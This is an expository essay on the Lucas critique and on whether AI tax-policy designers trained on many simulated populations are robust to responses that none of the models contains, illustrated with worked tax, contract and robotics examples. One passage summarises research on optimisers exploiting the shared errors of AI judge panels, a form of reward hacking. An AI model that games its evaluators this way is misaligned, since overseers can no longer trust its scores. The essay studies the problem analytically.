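# Does training economic policy on many behavioural models protect it against responses that none of the models contains?

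## The Lucas critique and training on many simulated populations

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists estimate under one policy, and use for forecasting, can change when the policy changes, because people adapt to it. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to the AI systems that researchers have built since about 2020 to design taxes and other economic rules inside simulated economies. Nobody knows exactly how real people will respond to a new tax, so some of these systems train against many simulated populations, which differ in how much they value leisure, say, or in how consistently they pursue their own interests. A policy that works across all of these populations should still work if any one of them is modelled wrongly. Whether it would also work if people responded in a way that none of the simulations contains, such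 as by finding a new way to relabel income, depends on what the simulations vary.

### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists then used to compare policies. Such a model consists of equations for spending, investment, wages and so on, with coefficients fitted to past data. To evaluate a policy, the economist enters it into the equations and keeps the coefficients fixed. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what it is sensible to expect. Hence "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this success is no evidence about how they would perform under a different policy.

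His easiest example is household spending. In the theory he used, which comes from Milton Friedman, people spend a fixed share $k$ of their *permanent income*: the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the whole uneven stream they expect. In symbols,

$$y^p_t = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^i\,E(y_{t+i}\mid I_t),$$

where $y_{t+i}$ is income $i$ years ahead, $E(\cdot\mid I_t)$ is the household's forecast from what it knows in year $t$, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's money relative to this year's.

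An outsider cannot observe permanent income. But if income has moved as a mixture of lasting shifts and passing luck, the household's best forecast is a weighted average of its incomes so far, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each year back. Spending $c_t$ then follows an equation in things an outsider can observe, plus some noise $u_t$:

$$c_t = k(1-\beta)\,y_t + k\beta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j y_{t-j} + u_t.$$

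An econometrician who fits this equation will predict the household well for as long as its income goes on behaving as before.

Suppose the government promises the household an extra 1,000 a year for ever, and the household believes it. With $k=0.9$, $\beta=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.6$ (illustrative values, since Lucas works in symbols), permanent income immediately rises by 1,000 and spending by 900. The fitted equation predicts a rise in spending of only 387 in the first year, 592 in the second and 715 in the third, because its coefficients reflect the old pattern of income, in which a good year was partly luck. If the household instead receives 1,000 as a bonus that it knows won't be repeated, permanent income rises by 50 and spending by 45, but the equation again predicts 387 in the first year. Although it was fitted to good data, the equation predicts far too small a response to the permanent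 change and far too large a response to the temporary one.

The error fades over the years if the payment is constant, but Lucas shows that if the payment grows by a steady percentage, the proportional error persists and can go in either direction. Looking only a few months ahead does not avoid the problem either. A tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary cuts disposable income but barely changes spending, so the ratio of spending to disposable income jumps immediately.

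The errors can be large. Lucas reworked a respected estimate of how an investment tax credit affects firms' equipment purchases. The estimate assumed that firms regard every credit as permanent, but firms that know a credit will soon lapse have a reason to buy before it does. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, he put the effect at about 4.5 times the standard figure, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the ratio somewhat.

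Lucas proposed estimating how the behavioural parameters themselves depend on the policy rule, and he thought this feasible for rules that people know and understand. He held that even his own consumption theory gives no forecast for policies that work by fooling people or that arrive as a series of unexplained decisions. On his account, outsiders can predict responses only when they and the people concerned "share a common view of the nature of the shocks". So the original paper already identifies cases where better modelling of known behaviour does not help.

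### Structural parameters

Economists who follow Lucas's advice try to build models from parameters that do not change when policy does, which they call *structural*. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from his commute between Philadelphia and Boston. He buys a business-class ticket if it is cheap enough, and otherwise flies economy and gambles on a free upgrade. An airline with enough ticket data could estimate how sensitive he is to the business fare. But if the airline then tightened its upgrade rules in a way that favoured travellers like him, he would face fewer rivals for the spare seats, gamble more readily, and become more sensitive to the fare. The airline could not work out the size of that change from its old ticket data, but it could do so with a model of how he chooses between tickets, if the model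 included his aversion to risk, which the upgrade rules presumably do not affect.

Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, defines structural parameters as invariant to a class of interventions, an idea he traces to Leonid Hurwicz in 1962, and adds that this means "not necessarily all interventions." For example, a traveller's attitude to risk might stay the same under any change in upgrade rules but shift under a reform that put his pension in doubt.

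*How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) estimated a model of the economy in which supposedly structural parameters could drift over time. It found strong evidence that they did, and that the parameters describing price-setting moved together with inflation. Many standard models fix how often firms get the chance to change their prices. If that frequency moves with inflation, and policy moves inflation, then the frequency is structural only for policies that keep inflation roughly where it was. The finding is a correlation and does not establish causation, but it is a warning for anyone who builds a simulator, because a simulator treats whatever it holds fixed as structural for every policy the designer might try.

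### How a policy designer learns

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a general framework for economic simulation, describes the training of a policy designer as a game between a leader and followers. The designer leads by setting the rules, and the simulated households follow, each learning by trial and error which behaviour earns it the highest reward under those rules. The designer adjusts the rules to raise its own reward, for instance the sum of the households' well-being. The two sides take turns updating many times, and the procedure aims to reach a point where neither gains by changing.

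In their tax example, the government sets the average rate and progressivity of two taxes, one on income and one on assets. A household observes these settings, the going wage, and its own wealth, income and productivity, then chooses what share of its resources to save and how many hours to work. *TaxAgent* (2025) has a similar loop in which language models replace predetermined behavioural rules.

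Each household's behaviour is a function of the tax, so nobody has to extrapolate a saving rate from an old regime to a new one. When Evans and colleagues let their designer set taxes, households worked less, saved less and consumed more, partly because asset taxes were higher. The fitted consumption equation does not recalculate behaviour in this way.

One simulated population is still only one guess about the real one, which is the reason to train on many. Let $p$ be a policy and $m$ a *behavioural model*, a mathematical description of how the members of a population act, given a policy. Let $M$ be the *model class*: all the behavioural models that one can obtain by varying chosen parameters, such as risk aversion or the taste for leisure, while actions, information and institutions stay fixed. And let $W(p,m)$ be the score, usually some measure of social welfare, that results when population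 $m$ lives under policy $p$. *Randomised training* solves

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\,[\,W(p,m)\,],$$

where $D$ is the probability distribution from which the trainer draws a model out of $M$ for each round, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. *Worst-case training* solves

$$\max_{p}\; \min_{m\in M}\, W(p,m).$$

Here the inner minimum is each policy's worst result across the members of $M$, and the designer chooses the policy whose worst result is best. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses this second form to design taxes. Its set depends on the policy. For each tax, the set contains the responses that roughly self-interested taxpayers might settle into, including taxpayers who make mistakes or whose aims differ slightly from what the designer assumed.

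The two objectives can pick different policies. Take two tax rates and two behavioural models, with invented scores:

| Policy | People respond weakly | People respond strongly | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% tax | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 50% tax | 16 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Randomised training with equal odds yields the 50% tax, and worst-case training yields the 30% tax. In both cases the modeller chose the table's columns beforehand.

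### Variation inside the class and responses outside it

*Parametric variation* is a difference between populations that some setting of the model's parameters can express. The two columns above are an example: the same people with a weaker or stronger reaction to tax. A *structural response* is one that no parameter setting in the class can express. (The adjective is awkward here. A structural parameter is one that stays put under a policy change; a structural response alters the form of the behaviour itself.)

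The most obvious structural response is a new action. For example, a self-employed plumber who faces a higher tax on earnings might set up a company, bill her customers through it and pay herself in dividends. If simulated households can choose only their working hours and savings, none of them will set up a company, however much they value leisure or however irrational they are.

People may also change how they form expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) gives the example of a new fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more, and a standard model captures that. But they may also take the tax as a sign of trouble in the economy and start saving. If simulated households forecast with a fixed formula that leaves out tax announcements, a modeller can't produce this second response by varying the formula's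 coefficients, however widely.

Institutions and coordination can change too. In the same example, resentment of the tax spreads as people talk, until they join a boycott meant to paralyse the economy. A simulation in which households interact only through prices and wages cannot produce this, whatever the parameters of each household.

Castañeda and Guerrero write a person's action as $a(p,\omega)$ when a policy $p$ changes only incentives, where $\omega$ stands for how the person thinks the world works. If the policy also changes $\omega$, the action is $a(p,\omega(p))$, and estimates of the relationship made before the policy are misleading. They also list a case in which the fuel tax makes people care more about the environment. This change may or may not be structural in the sense used here, since the drivers' new taste could lie inside $M$ if $M$ already covers a wide range of tastes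 for fuel.

Worst-case training protects against such a shift, at least if the optimiser has really found the minimum. Its guaranteed score holds for every model in $M$, so the result can't fall below that score if people react to the policy by moving from one model in $M$ to another. Randomised training gives no such guarantee, because it weights models by $D$ and the policy may push people towards behaviours to which $D$ gave little weight. The worst-case method therefore addresses part of Lucas's concern, that parameters shift when policy does, provided that the shifts stay within $M$.

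Agents who re-optimise inside a simulator go somewhat further, but they can use only the actions and information they were given. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, to the government's options in an existing tax simulation. The simulated households still choose only a savings ratio and an amount of labour, whereas real recipients might also go back to college, move in with friends or leave a marriage. The worst-case version has the same limit, because in Zhao and colleagues' formulation even the widest set of responses contains only probability distributions over a list of actions fixed in advance. They name changes in the dynamics of the game as a possible topic for future work.

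### What wide training might still buy

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The AI Economist* that their tax-designing system "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt along with the policy, though they also cautioned that their simulation omits many of the decisions real people face. Evans and colleagues claim only that adaptive agents help to mitigate the critique. This milder claim is right, because letting agents re-optimise deals with Lucas's consumption example but not with the plumber's company.

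The more interesting case for optimism comes from engineering, where randomised training is called domain randomisation. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025), which concerns the control of living cells in production processes, randomises reaction rates partly to stand in for "wrong/oversimplified model assumptions". The idea is that a controller trained on many versions of the world cannot rely on the quirks of any of them, so it has to rely on what they have in common. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), on software agents that use tools, adds that broad sampling makes the real environment less likely to fall outside the training range, and that some methods keep widening the range as the agent becomes more competent. Training on many populations also rewards a tax designer for revising its rates well, if it can observe revenue as it comes in, and that skill might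 carry over to a population nobody modelled.

Sceptics reply that the method makes a policy robust only to the variations the modeller thought to include. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the training distribution as the range of variations the policy should be robust to, and warns that widening it makes learning harder and can make policies more conservative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that randomisation can help when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but that it guarantees nothing under arbitrary conditions. Economic policy faces a further difficulty that robot controllers do not face with friction, because taxpayers can gain money by finding ways around a tax.

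Much therefore depends on what counts as "near". Suppose that people in the invented table discover how to relabel their wages as untaxed income. If relabelling requires an accountant whose fee is worth paying only at the 50% rate, the 30% tax that worst-case training chose keeps its score of 8, so the training has also protected against a response that no one modelled. If relabelling is free, both taxes lose most of their revenue and the score of 8 no longer holds, because it relied on *realizability*, the assumption that the real population is one member of $M$. The training run would look the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the score will hold.

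## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Theorems about randomised and worst-case training establish real protection, some of it surprisingly strong. But nearly all of them assume realizability (that the true model is among those considered) or a close substitute, and a structural response violates realizability by definition. The theorems' implications for an unforeseen response therefore depend on where each proof uses the assumption and how much of the argument still holds without it.

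### Randomised training and the list of candidates

The main theorems on randomised training come from robotics. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) considers a controller that acts for $H$ steps in an environment it cannot identify beforehand. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and collects a reward of at most 1. The model class $M$ contains $N$ environments, which differ in how actions lead from one state to the next (because of different friction, for example). Randomised training draws each environment with equal probability and produces a controller with memory, whose actions can depend on everything it has observed during the run. The controller's *gap* is how much less reward it collects in the real environment than a controller designed for that environment.

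Suppose that any two environments in the class differ noticeably in at least one situation: the probabilities of what happens next differ there by at least $\delta$. Then

$$\text{gap} = O\!\left(\frac{D N^3 \log(NH)\,\log^2(SNH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $D$ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. As $H$ grows, the gap grows only like $\log^3 H$, and Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tightened this to $\log H$. If some environments in the class are nearly indistinguishable, the bound becomes

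$$\text{gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{N^3 H\log(NH)}\right),$$

which is roughly of order $\sqrt{H}$. Over a horizon four times as long, the total loss about doubles, so the loss per step halves. Chen and colleagues also prove that no controller can beat order $\sqrt{H}$ in general. These are strong results for a controller that has never trained on real data.

The proof is short enough to show where realizability comes in. Chen and colleagues construct a comparison controller by hand. In the well-separated case, it tries informative actions, eliminates the candidates that do not fit what it sees, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Suppose that it loses at most $C$ in every environment in the class. The trained controller has the best average over the class, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any single environment is at most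 $N$ times that:

$$\text{gap}(m^*) \;\le\; \sum_{m\in M}\text{gap}(m) \;\le\; NC,$$

where $m^*$ is the real environment. The first inequality holds because $m^*$ is one of the terms in the sum. If reality is not in $M$, the sum has no term for it, and the argument gives no bound at all. Chen and colleagues state the assumption openly when they set up the problem.

Most real classes contain infinitely many models, because friction or risk aversion can take any value in a range. The theorem for this case also requires that training sometimes draws an environment close to the real one. The main term of the bound is the comparison controller's loss divided by the probability of such a draw, so if one draw in a hundred is close enough, the term is a hundred times that loss. Widening the class to make it more likely to include the real environment weakens the bound, because close draws become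 rarer.

The guarantee also assumes that a controller can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Chen and colleagues show that without such a limit, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. This matters for taxes because a controller that learns by trial has to be able to undo its trials, as a robot arm does when it swings back to where it was. People's responses to a tax may not reverse so easily. For example, a taxpayer who has paid a lawyer to set up a company may well keep it when the rate comes down again.

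### Worst-case training and the list of actions

The set of responses that Zhao and colleagues train against consists of approximate equilibria. Let $A_i$ be the list of actions open to person $i$, and $u_i$ the payoff that person gets from everyone's actions together. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over everyone's joint actions from which nobody would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. In an approximate equilibrium people may leave some gain unclaimed, up to a slack $\varepsilon_i$:

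$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a)] + \varepsilon_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i})]\quad\text{for every } a'_i\in A_i,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for what the others do.

Their Proposition 1 concerns people who depart from the designer's assumptions in any of three ways. Their payoffs may differ from the designer's estimates by up to $\gamma_s$, they may fall short of their best payoff by up to $\gamma_p$, or they may look ahead and count future payoffs with a discount factor $\gamma_m$. According to the proposition, everything such people might settle into lies within the approximate equilibria with slack

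$$\varepsilon_i = \max\left\{\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma_m},\ \gamma_s,\ 2\gamma_p\right\},$$

where $\lVert u_i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest payoff in absolute size. A designer who does worst-case training over this set is then protected against all of these people.

A small game in the paper's appendix shows why this is useful. The leader can play safe and get 99 whatever the follower does, or take a risk and get 100 if the follower chooses left but 50 if the follower chooses right. The follower gets 100 for left and 99 for right. A leader who assumes the follower is perfectly rational takes the risk, and gets only 50 if the follower misjudges by a single point and chooses right. A leader trained against the worst case with a slack of 1 or more plays safe.

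To prove the proposition, Zhao and colleagues rewrite every flaw as an error in the person's payoffs. Payoffs are defined only on the actions in $A_i$, so an error in them can change how much the plumber of the previous section likes working 30 hours a week, but it cannot add "bill customers through a company" to the list. The proof also needs a small correction, and it holds with a larger $\varepsilon_i$. A payoff error can raise the value of the chosen action and lower that of the alternative at the same time, which requires a slack of $2\gamma_s$, and a person with several flaws needs the sum of the slacks, where the formula takes the largest.

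No amount of slack changes this. The foresight term $\lVert u_i\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma_m)$ exceeds the largest payoff whenever people look ahead at all. If payoffs are never negative, nobody can gain more than the largest payoff by switching, so with this constant every pattern of listed actions counts as an approximate equilibrium. The set now includes patterns in which people work at random or do not work at all, but still none in which anyone has a company. Such a broad set also gives little guidance, because if everyone might stop working, the guaranteed revenue is zero under any tax.

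In the formulas, the designer's payoff also depends only on the tax and the listed actions, so a given amount of work under a given tax always brings in the same revenue. Relabelling makes this untrue even if people work exactly as much as the model predicts.

Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, had earlier used approximate equilibria to forecast what happens when a market changes its rules, such as an auction house changing its auction format. Their method reports the best and worst outcomes consistent with a chosen slack. The new rules may introduce new actions, but the analyst has to specify them in advance. The bounds are intended for models that are "precisely incorrect but approximately true", and slack helps with such models. A model that leaves out relabelling is not approximately true when relabelling nearly doubles what a person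 keeps of each pound.

To find the minimum even within the class, the designer has to find the worst equilibrium, which is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of it in some games. In congestion games where the harm to each user rises linearly with use, for instance, the algorithm finds at least about 40% of the greatest possible harm. To train tax policies, they replace the proven learning procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the minimum they find is an estimate.

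### Simulators that are nearly right

Perhaps the real population need not be in the class, as long as it is close. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a paper on robot safety, give a counterexample. A controller makes one choice between two actions and then lands in one of two states for good. The active state yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the idle state yields neither. The controller should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a budget. The simulators are all alike, and each misjudges the chance of landing in the active state by a small amount $\eta$:

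| | Chance in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | $1/2+\eta$ | $1/2+2\eta$ |
| Action 2 | $1/2$ | $1/2+\eta$ |

If a cost one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, being in the active state from the next step onwards costs $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The budget in As and colleagues' example is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\frac12+\eta)$. In simulation, action 1 earns more than action 2 and exactly meets the budget, so training picks it. In reality it costs $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\frac12+2\eta)$, which is over budget however small $\eta$ is. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.05$, the budget is 4.95 and the real cost is 5.40. Worst-case training would make the same choice, because the worst of several identical simulators is no worse than their average.

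A policy trained on nearly accurate simulators can break a strict limit, but only by a little. The overspend in the example is $\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero as the simulators improve. With $\eta=0.01$, the budget is 4.59 and the cost is 4.68. As and colleagues prove more generally that the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most a constant times the average distance between simulators and reality, taken over the situations that the policy gets into. The bound is exact in their example.

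The bound requires the distance to be small in the situations the new policy creates. This condition is important for taxes because a simulator can match every situation on record perfectly and still be far off under a tax nobody has tried.

### A tax with one missing response

A worked example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that when people face a tax rate $t$, they earn $(1-t)^e$ as a fraction of what they would earn untaxed. The exponent $e$ measures how strongly they respond, and revenue is

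$$R(t)=t\,(1-t)^e.$$

The designer trains on every $e$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At any given rate, revenue is lowest when people respond most strongly, so worst-case training maximises $R$ at $e=0.5$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t=1/(1+e)=2/3$, with a guaranteed revenue of $\frac23\sqrt{1/3}=0.385$. (Randomised training with every $e$ equally likely would choose about 78%.)

The true value of $e$ is 0.5, which is within the designer's range. But people can also relabel their income, as real taxpayers sometimes do. The government taxes relabelled income at 20%, and relabelling uses up another 15% of income in fees and trouble. People who relabel keep 65%, so everybody relabels once the ordinary tax exceeds 35%. They then earn $0.65^{0.5}=0.806$, and the government collects $0.2\times0.806=0.161$, which is 42% of the guaranteed minimum. A tax of 35% would have raised $0.35\times0.806=0.282$.

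People work more than the model predicts, earning 0.806 instead of 0.577. According to the model, that much work should bring in 0.537 in tax. No value of $e$ has people earning more and paying less tax, so the designer's range for $e$, though correct, gives no warning of this response.

Widening the class until it covers what happened does not remove the shortfall. An exponent of 1.29 reproduces the revenue of 0.161 at a tax of 2/3. With $e$ running up to 1.29, worst-case training picks a tax of 44% and guarantees revenue of 0.208, but everybody still relabels and revenue is still 0.161.

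If the designer keeps refitting the upper end of the range to the latest revenue, the tax falls to 36.5%, then to 35.7%, and stops there. The largest exponent is then 1.80, and the model predicts revenue of 0.161, which is what the government collects. Because the prediction matches, the designer has no reason to try 35%, where the model is wrong. It also predicts 0.161 there, but the government would collect 0.282.

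| Largest $e$ in the class | Tax chosen | Guaranteed revenue | Actual revenue, relabelling possible | Actual revenue, relabelling impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 0.385 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| 1.29 | 43.6% | 0.208 | 0.161 | 0.328 |
| 1.80 | 35.7% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.286 |
| 1.86 | 35.0% | 0.157 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

Widening the range to 1.86 lowers the tax to 35%, which stops relabelling. This protection is accidental, because no model in the class represents relabelling. If relabelling used up 10% of income instead of 15%, people would start doing it at a tax of 30%, and the 35% tax would raise only 0.167. If relabelling is impossible, the cautious tax gives up 27% of the revenue the original tax would have raised. A wide class makes policy more cautious in general, but whether it is cautious enough to prevent a particular unlisted response depends on figures the designer doesn't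 have. To do better, a theory has to represent unlisted actions in some way. Work on contracts with agents whose full range of actions is unknown tries to do this.

### Agreement among models that share an omission

Suppose the designer uses a hundred models, with exponents $e$ spread between 0.1 and 0.5, to predict the revenue from a tax of 2/3. The predictions lie between 0.385 and 0.597, and they would be the same whether or not any accountant offers relabelling. The fact that all hundred predict at least 0.385 is therefore evidence only that revenue does not depend too strongly on $e$, not that it would hold up under relabelling.

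Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this point. They study panels of AI judges that score the answers of other AI systems, but the algebra applies to any panel of models that score options. Each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. If the true quality rises by any amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay unchanged. So nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an answer is good or all the judges overrate it.

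If each of $J$ judges has an error made up of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$ of its own, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j).$$

The shared part of the error does not affect how much the judges disagree. If the shared and individual parts each have variance 1, the average error of ten judges has variance 1.1, and a thousand judges reduce it only to 1.001.

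This limits a natural remedy, which As and colleagues use for robots, of making the policy avoid situations where the simulators' predictions spread widely. They prove that the spread can stand in for the simulators' error, but only by assuming that reality is close to the average of the simulators, in a sense that rules out any event to which every simulator gives probability zero. They also assume a minimum amount of spread, and note that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the spread underestimates any mismatch. The predictions of the hundred tax models collapse in this way, since all of them predict zero relabelled income.

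Agreement among models is stronger evidence when the models come from teams that made different assumptions, because they are then less likely to leave out the same things. Varying one parameter of a single model does not make shared omissions any less likely. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires either an outside measurement or further assumptions about how the errors arise. For a tax, the obvious outside measurement is the amount people actually pay.

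Optimisation makes matters worse because the designer picks the tax that scores best, and a tax can score well either because it is good or because the models overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that when a search takes the best of $K$ candidates, the expected overstatement is at most a constant offset plus $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ describes the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the second term by 41%. As the panel grows, the judges' individual errors cancel and $v$ comes almost entirely from the errors they share, so searching more candidates mainly exploits those shared errors.

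The point applies even more strongly to worst-case training, which judges a policy by its lowest score across the models. If one model gives a bad policy a realistic score, the other models' overestimates do no harm. Overestimates affect the result only when they occur in every model.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe the underlying mismatch in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*: builders usually fit a simulator to be accurate on average over recorded situations, but the optimiser's choice of policy then determines which situations occur. A simulator can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. In the tax example, the worst-case forecast, from the model with $e=0.5$, is exactly right for every rate up to 35%. Above 35%, true revenue is flat at 0.161, so the forecast overstates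 revenue most where the forecast is highest, at its optimum of 2/3.

Something similar seems to happen with real simulators. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared several fine-tuned copies of a simulator for a four-legged robot. Every copy predicted the robot's motion better than the original simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but most produced worse walking policies. The policies that failed strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original developers' policy. The audit did not establish the cause, but it shows that better predictions on recorded data do not guarantee better policies.

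Dann and colleagues propose to train the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest difference between simulated and real value:

$$\min_{\hat m}\ \max_{p}\ \bigl|\,W(p,m^*)-W(p,\hat m)\,\bigr|,$$

where $\hat m$ is the simulator, $m^*$ the real world and $p$ the policy. In their control experiments this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method addresses the right problem, but it needs real data from the situations in which the simulator is easiest to exploit. A robotics laboratory can collect such data, whereas a government would have to impose the 67% tax to find out what happens. The simulator must also be able to represent relabelling once the data reveal it.

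### What a designer with memory can do

Defenders of randomised training can reply that this argument treats the policy as a fixed number, whereas the controllers in Chen and colleagues' theorems learn from experience. A tax designer with a memory would see the revenue and adjust the rate.

This is an advantage when the population matches a model in the class. Suppose the designer starts with a tax rate of 2/3 and collects 0.597. Within the class, only $e=0.1$ fits that revenue, and the best tax rate for $e=0.1$ is 91%, which raises 0.715. One observation is enough to identify the population, so the designer can do far better than with any single cautious rate.

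Now suppose it collects 0.161. No exponent between 0.1 and 0.5 gives so little revenue at that rate, so a procedure that eliminates candidates will eliminate all of them. A procedure that keeps the best-fitting candidate will keep $e=0.5$, for which the best tax is 2/3, and the rate will not change. A trained network might instead extrapolate the pattern it learned, that lower revenue calls for a lower tax. It may then follow the path in the table and settle at 35.7%. The theorems do not determine which of these will happen, because they cover only a controller's behaviour in environments from its class.

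The shortfall is useful only as a warning. If the figures are sound, revenue below the guaranteed minimum proves that actual behaviour lies outside the class. But refitting in response removes the warning, because at 35.7% the prediction matches the outcome.

Collecting more data beforehand does not help either. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that first fits the distribution of simulators to real records and then trains the policy on it. They prove that the fit converges to the truth as records accumulate, provided that the truth is among the candidate simulators and that the records include situations in which the candidates differ. When candidates agree on everything in the records, no method can tell them apart. If past tax rates never exceeded 35%, then a model with relabelling and one without it fit the records equally well, and further records from the same range only make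 the designer more certain that $e$ is 0.5 and that the best tax is 2/3.

When the truth is not in the class, Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit settles on whichever wrong simulator matches the data best. The policy then loses at most $4H^2\Delta$ more than it loses in the fitted simulator, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all situations, between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. This guarantee does not require realizability, but it is weak. Total reward cannot exceed $H$, so the bound is uninformative once $\Delta$ is above $1/(4H)$. For a tax that the designer reviews every quarter for ten years ($H = 40$), that threshold is 0.6%. A response that everybody adopts and no simulator contains can push $\Delta$ close to 1.

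A designer could drop the models, try different rates and keep whichever raises the most. This works in the example, because trying 35% makes revenue jump to 0.282. The protection then comes from experimenting on the real population, and training on many simulated ones contributes little. Experimenting also depends on people going back to their old behaviour, which is the assumption hidden in $D$. Suppose that of the 15% that relabelling uses up, 10 points pay for setting up the arrangement and only 5 for keeping it going. Once people have paid the 10 points, they keep 75% of relabelled income and go on relabelling at any tax above 25%. A designer who starts at 67% and later cuts the rate to 35% then collects 0.173, instead of the 0.282 that 35% would have raised if tried first.

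## Theories that allow for unlisted responses

A designer who cannot list every response may still limit the damage from the unlisted ones. The clearest example comes from contract theory, which studies a *principal*, such as the owner of a business, who pays an *agent* to produce something but cannot watch him work. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considered a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but doesn't know what the others are, or even have probabilities for what they might be.

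### A guarantee against unknown actions

In Carroll's model, each action costs the agent something and produces an output, which may be partly random. The principal sees the output but not the action. The agent can take any action the principal knows about, and may also have any others. He knows all his options and picks the one with the highest expected pay minus cost. The contract can never pay him less than zero. The principal judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could bring across every possible set of actions that includes the known ones.

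Suppose the agent keeps a fixed share $a$ of output, and let $V$ be what his best known action earns him after costs. Whatever else he can do, that action is still open to him, so he will choose something worth at least $V$. His costs are never negative, so his expected pay must also be at least $V$. And for each unit that he receives, the principal receives $(1-a)/a$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}] \;=\; \frac{1-a}{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{pay}] \;\ge\; \frac{1-a}{a}\,V .$$

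The derivation uses nothing about the unlisted actions except that they do not have negative costs.

Suppose a known action produces output of 100 and costs the agent 25. If the agent keeps half the output, he earns $V=50-25=25$, and the principal's guaranteed profit is also 25. Suppose the agent then discovers an action that produces 51 and costs him nothing. It pays him 25.5, so he switches, and the principal's profit falls from 50 to 25.5. Her profit cannot fall below 25, because any action with output under 50 would pay the agent less than the 25 he already earns.

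Half is the best share in this example. For a known action with expected output $y$ and cost $c$, the guarantee is highest at $a=\sqrt{c/y}$, where it equals $(\sqrt{y}-\sqrt{c})^2$. Carroll proves that no contract of any other shape guarantees more. A contract that lets the agent keep the first 50 units of output and nothing beyond also pays him 50 for the known action, but an effortless action with output 26 would pay him 26 and leave the principal with nothing.

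The half share protects the principal against surprises, but she earns less if none occurs. She then keeps 50 of an output of 100. If she were certain that the agent had no other productive action, she could pay him slightly over 25 and keep almost 75.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) show in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* that she can do better by drawing the share at random. In the example, the best lottery draws shares between 0 and about 62%, with higher shares more likely, and raises the guarantee from 25 to about 38. This works only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. If accountants design their schemes after seeing the tax rate, the guarantee stays at 25.

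A government that taxes income at a flat rate is in the same position as the principal, with a tax rate of $1-a$. Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, extends the argument to workers who differ in productivity and a government that cares about both their welfare and its revenue. The government knows some of the ways each type of worker can earn income and allows for any others. Vairo proves that the government can always achieve the best possible worst-case outcome with marginal tax rates that never fall as income rises.

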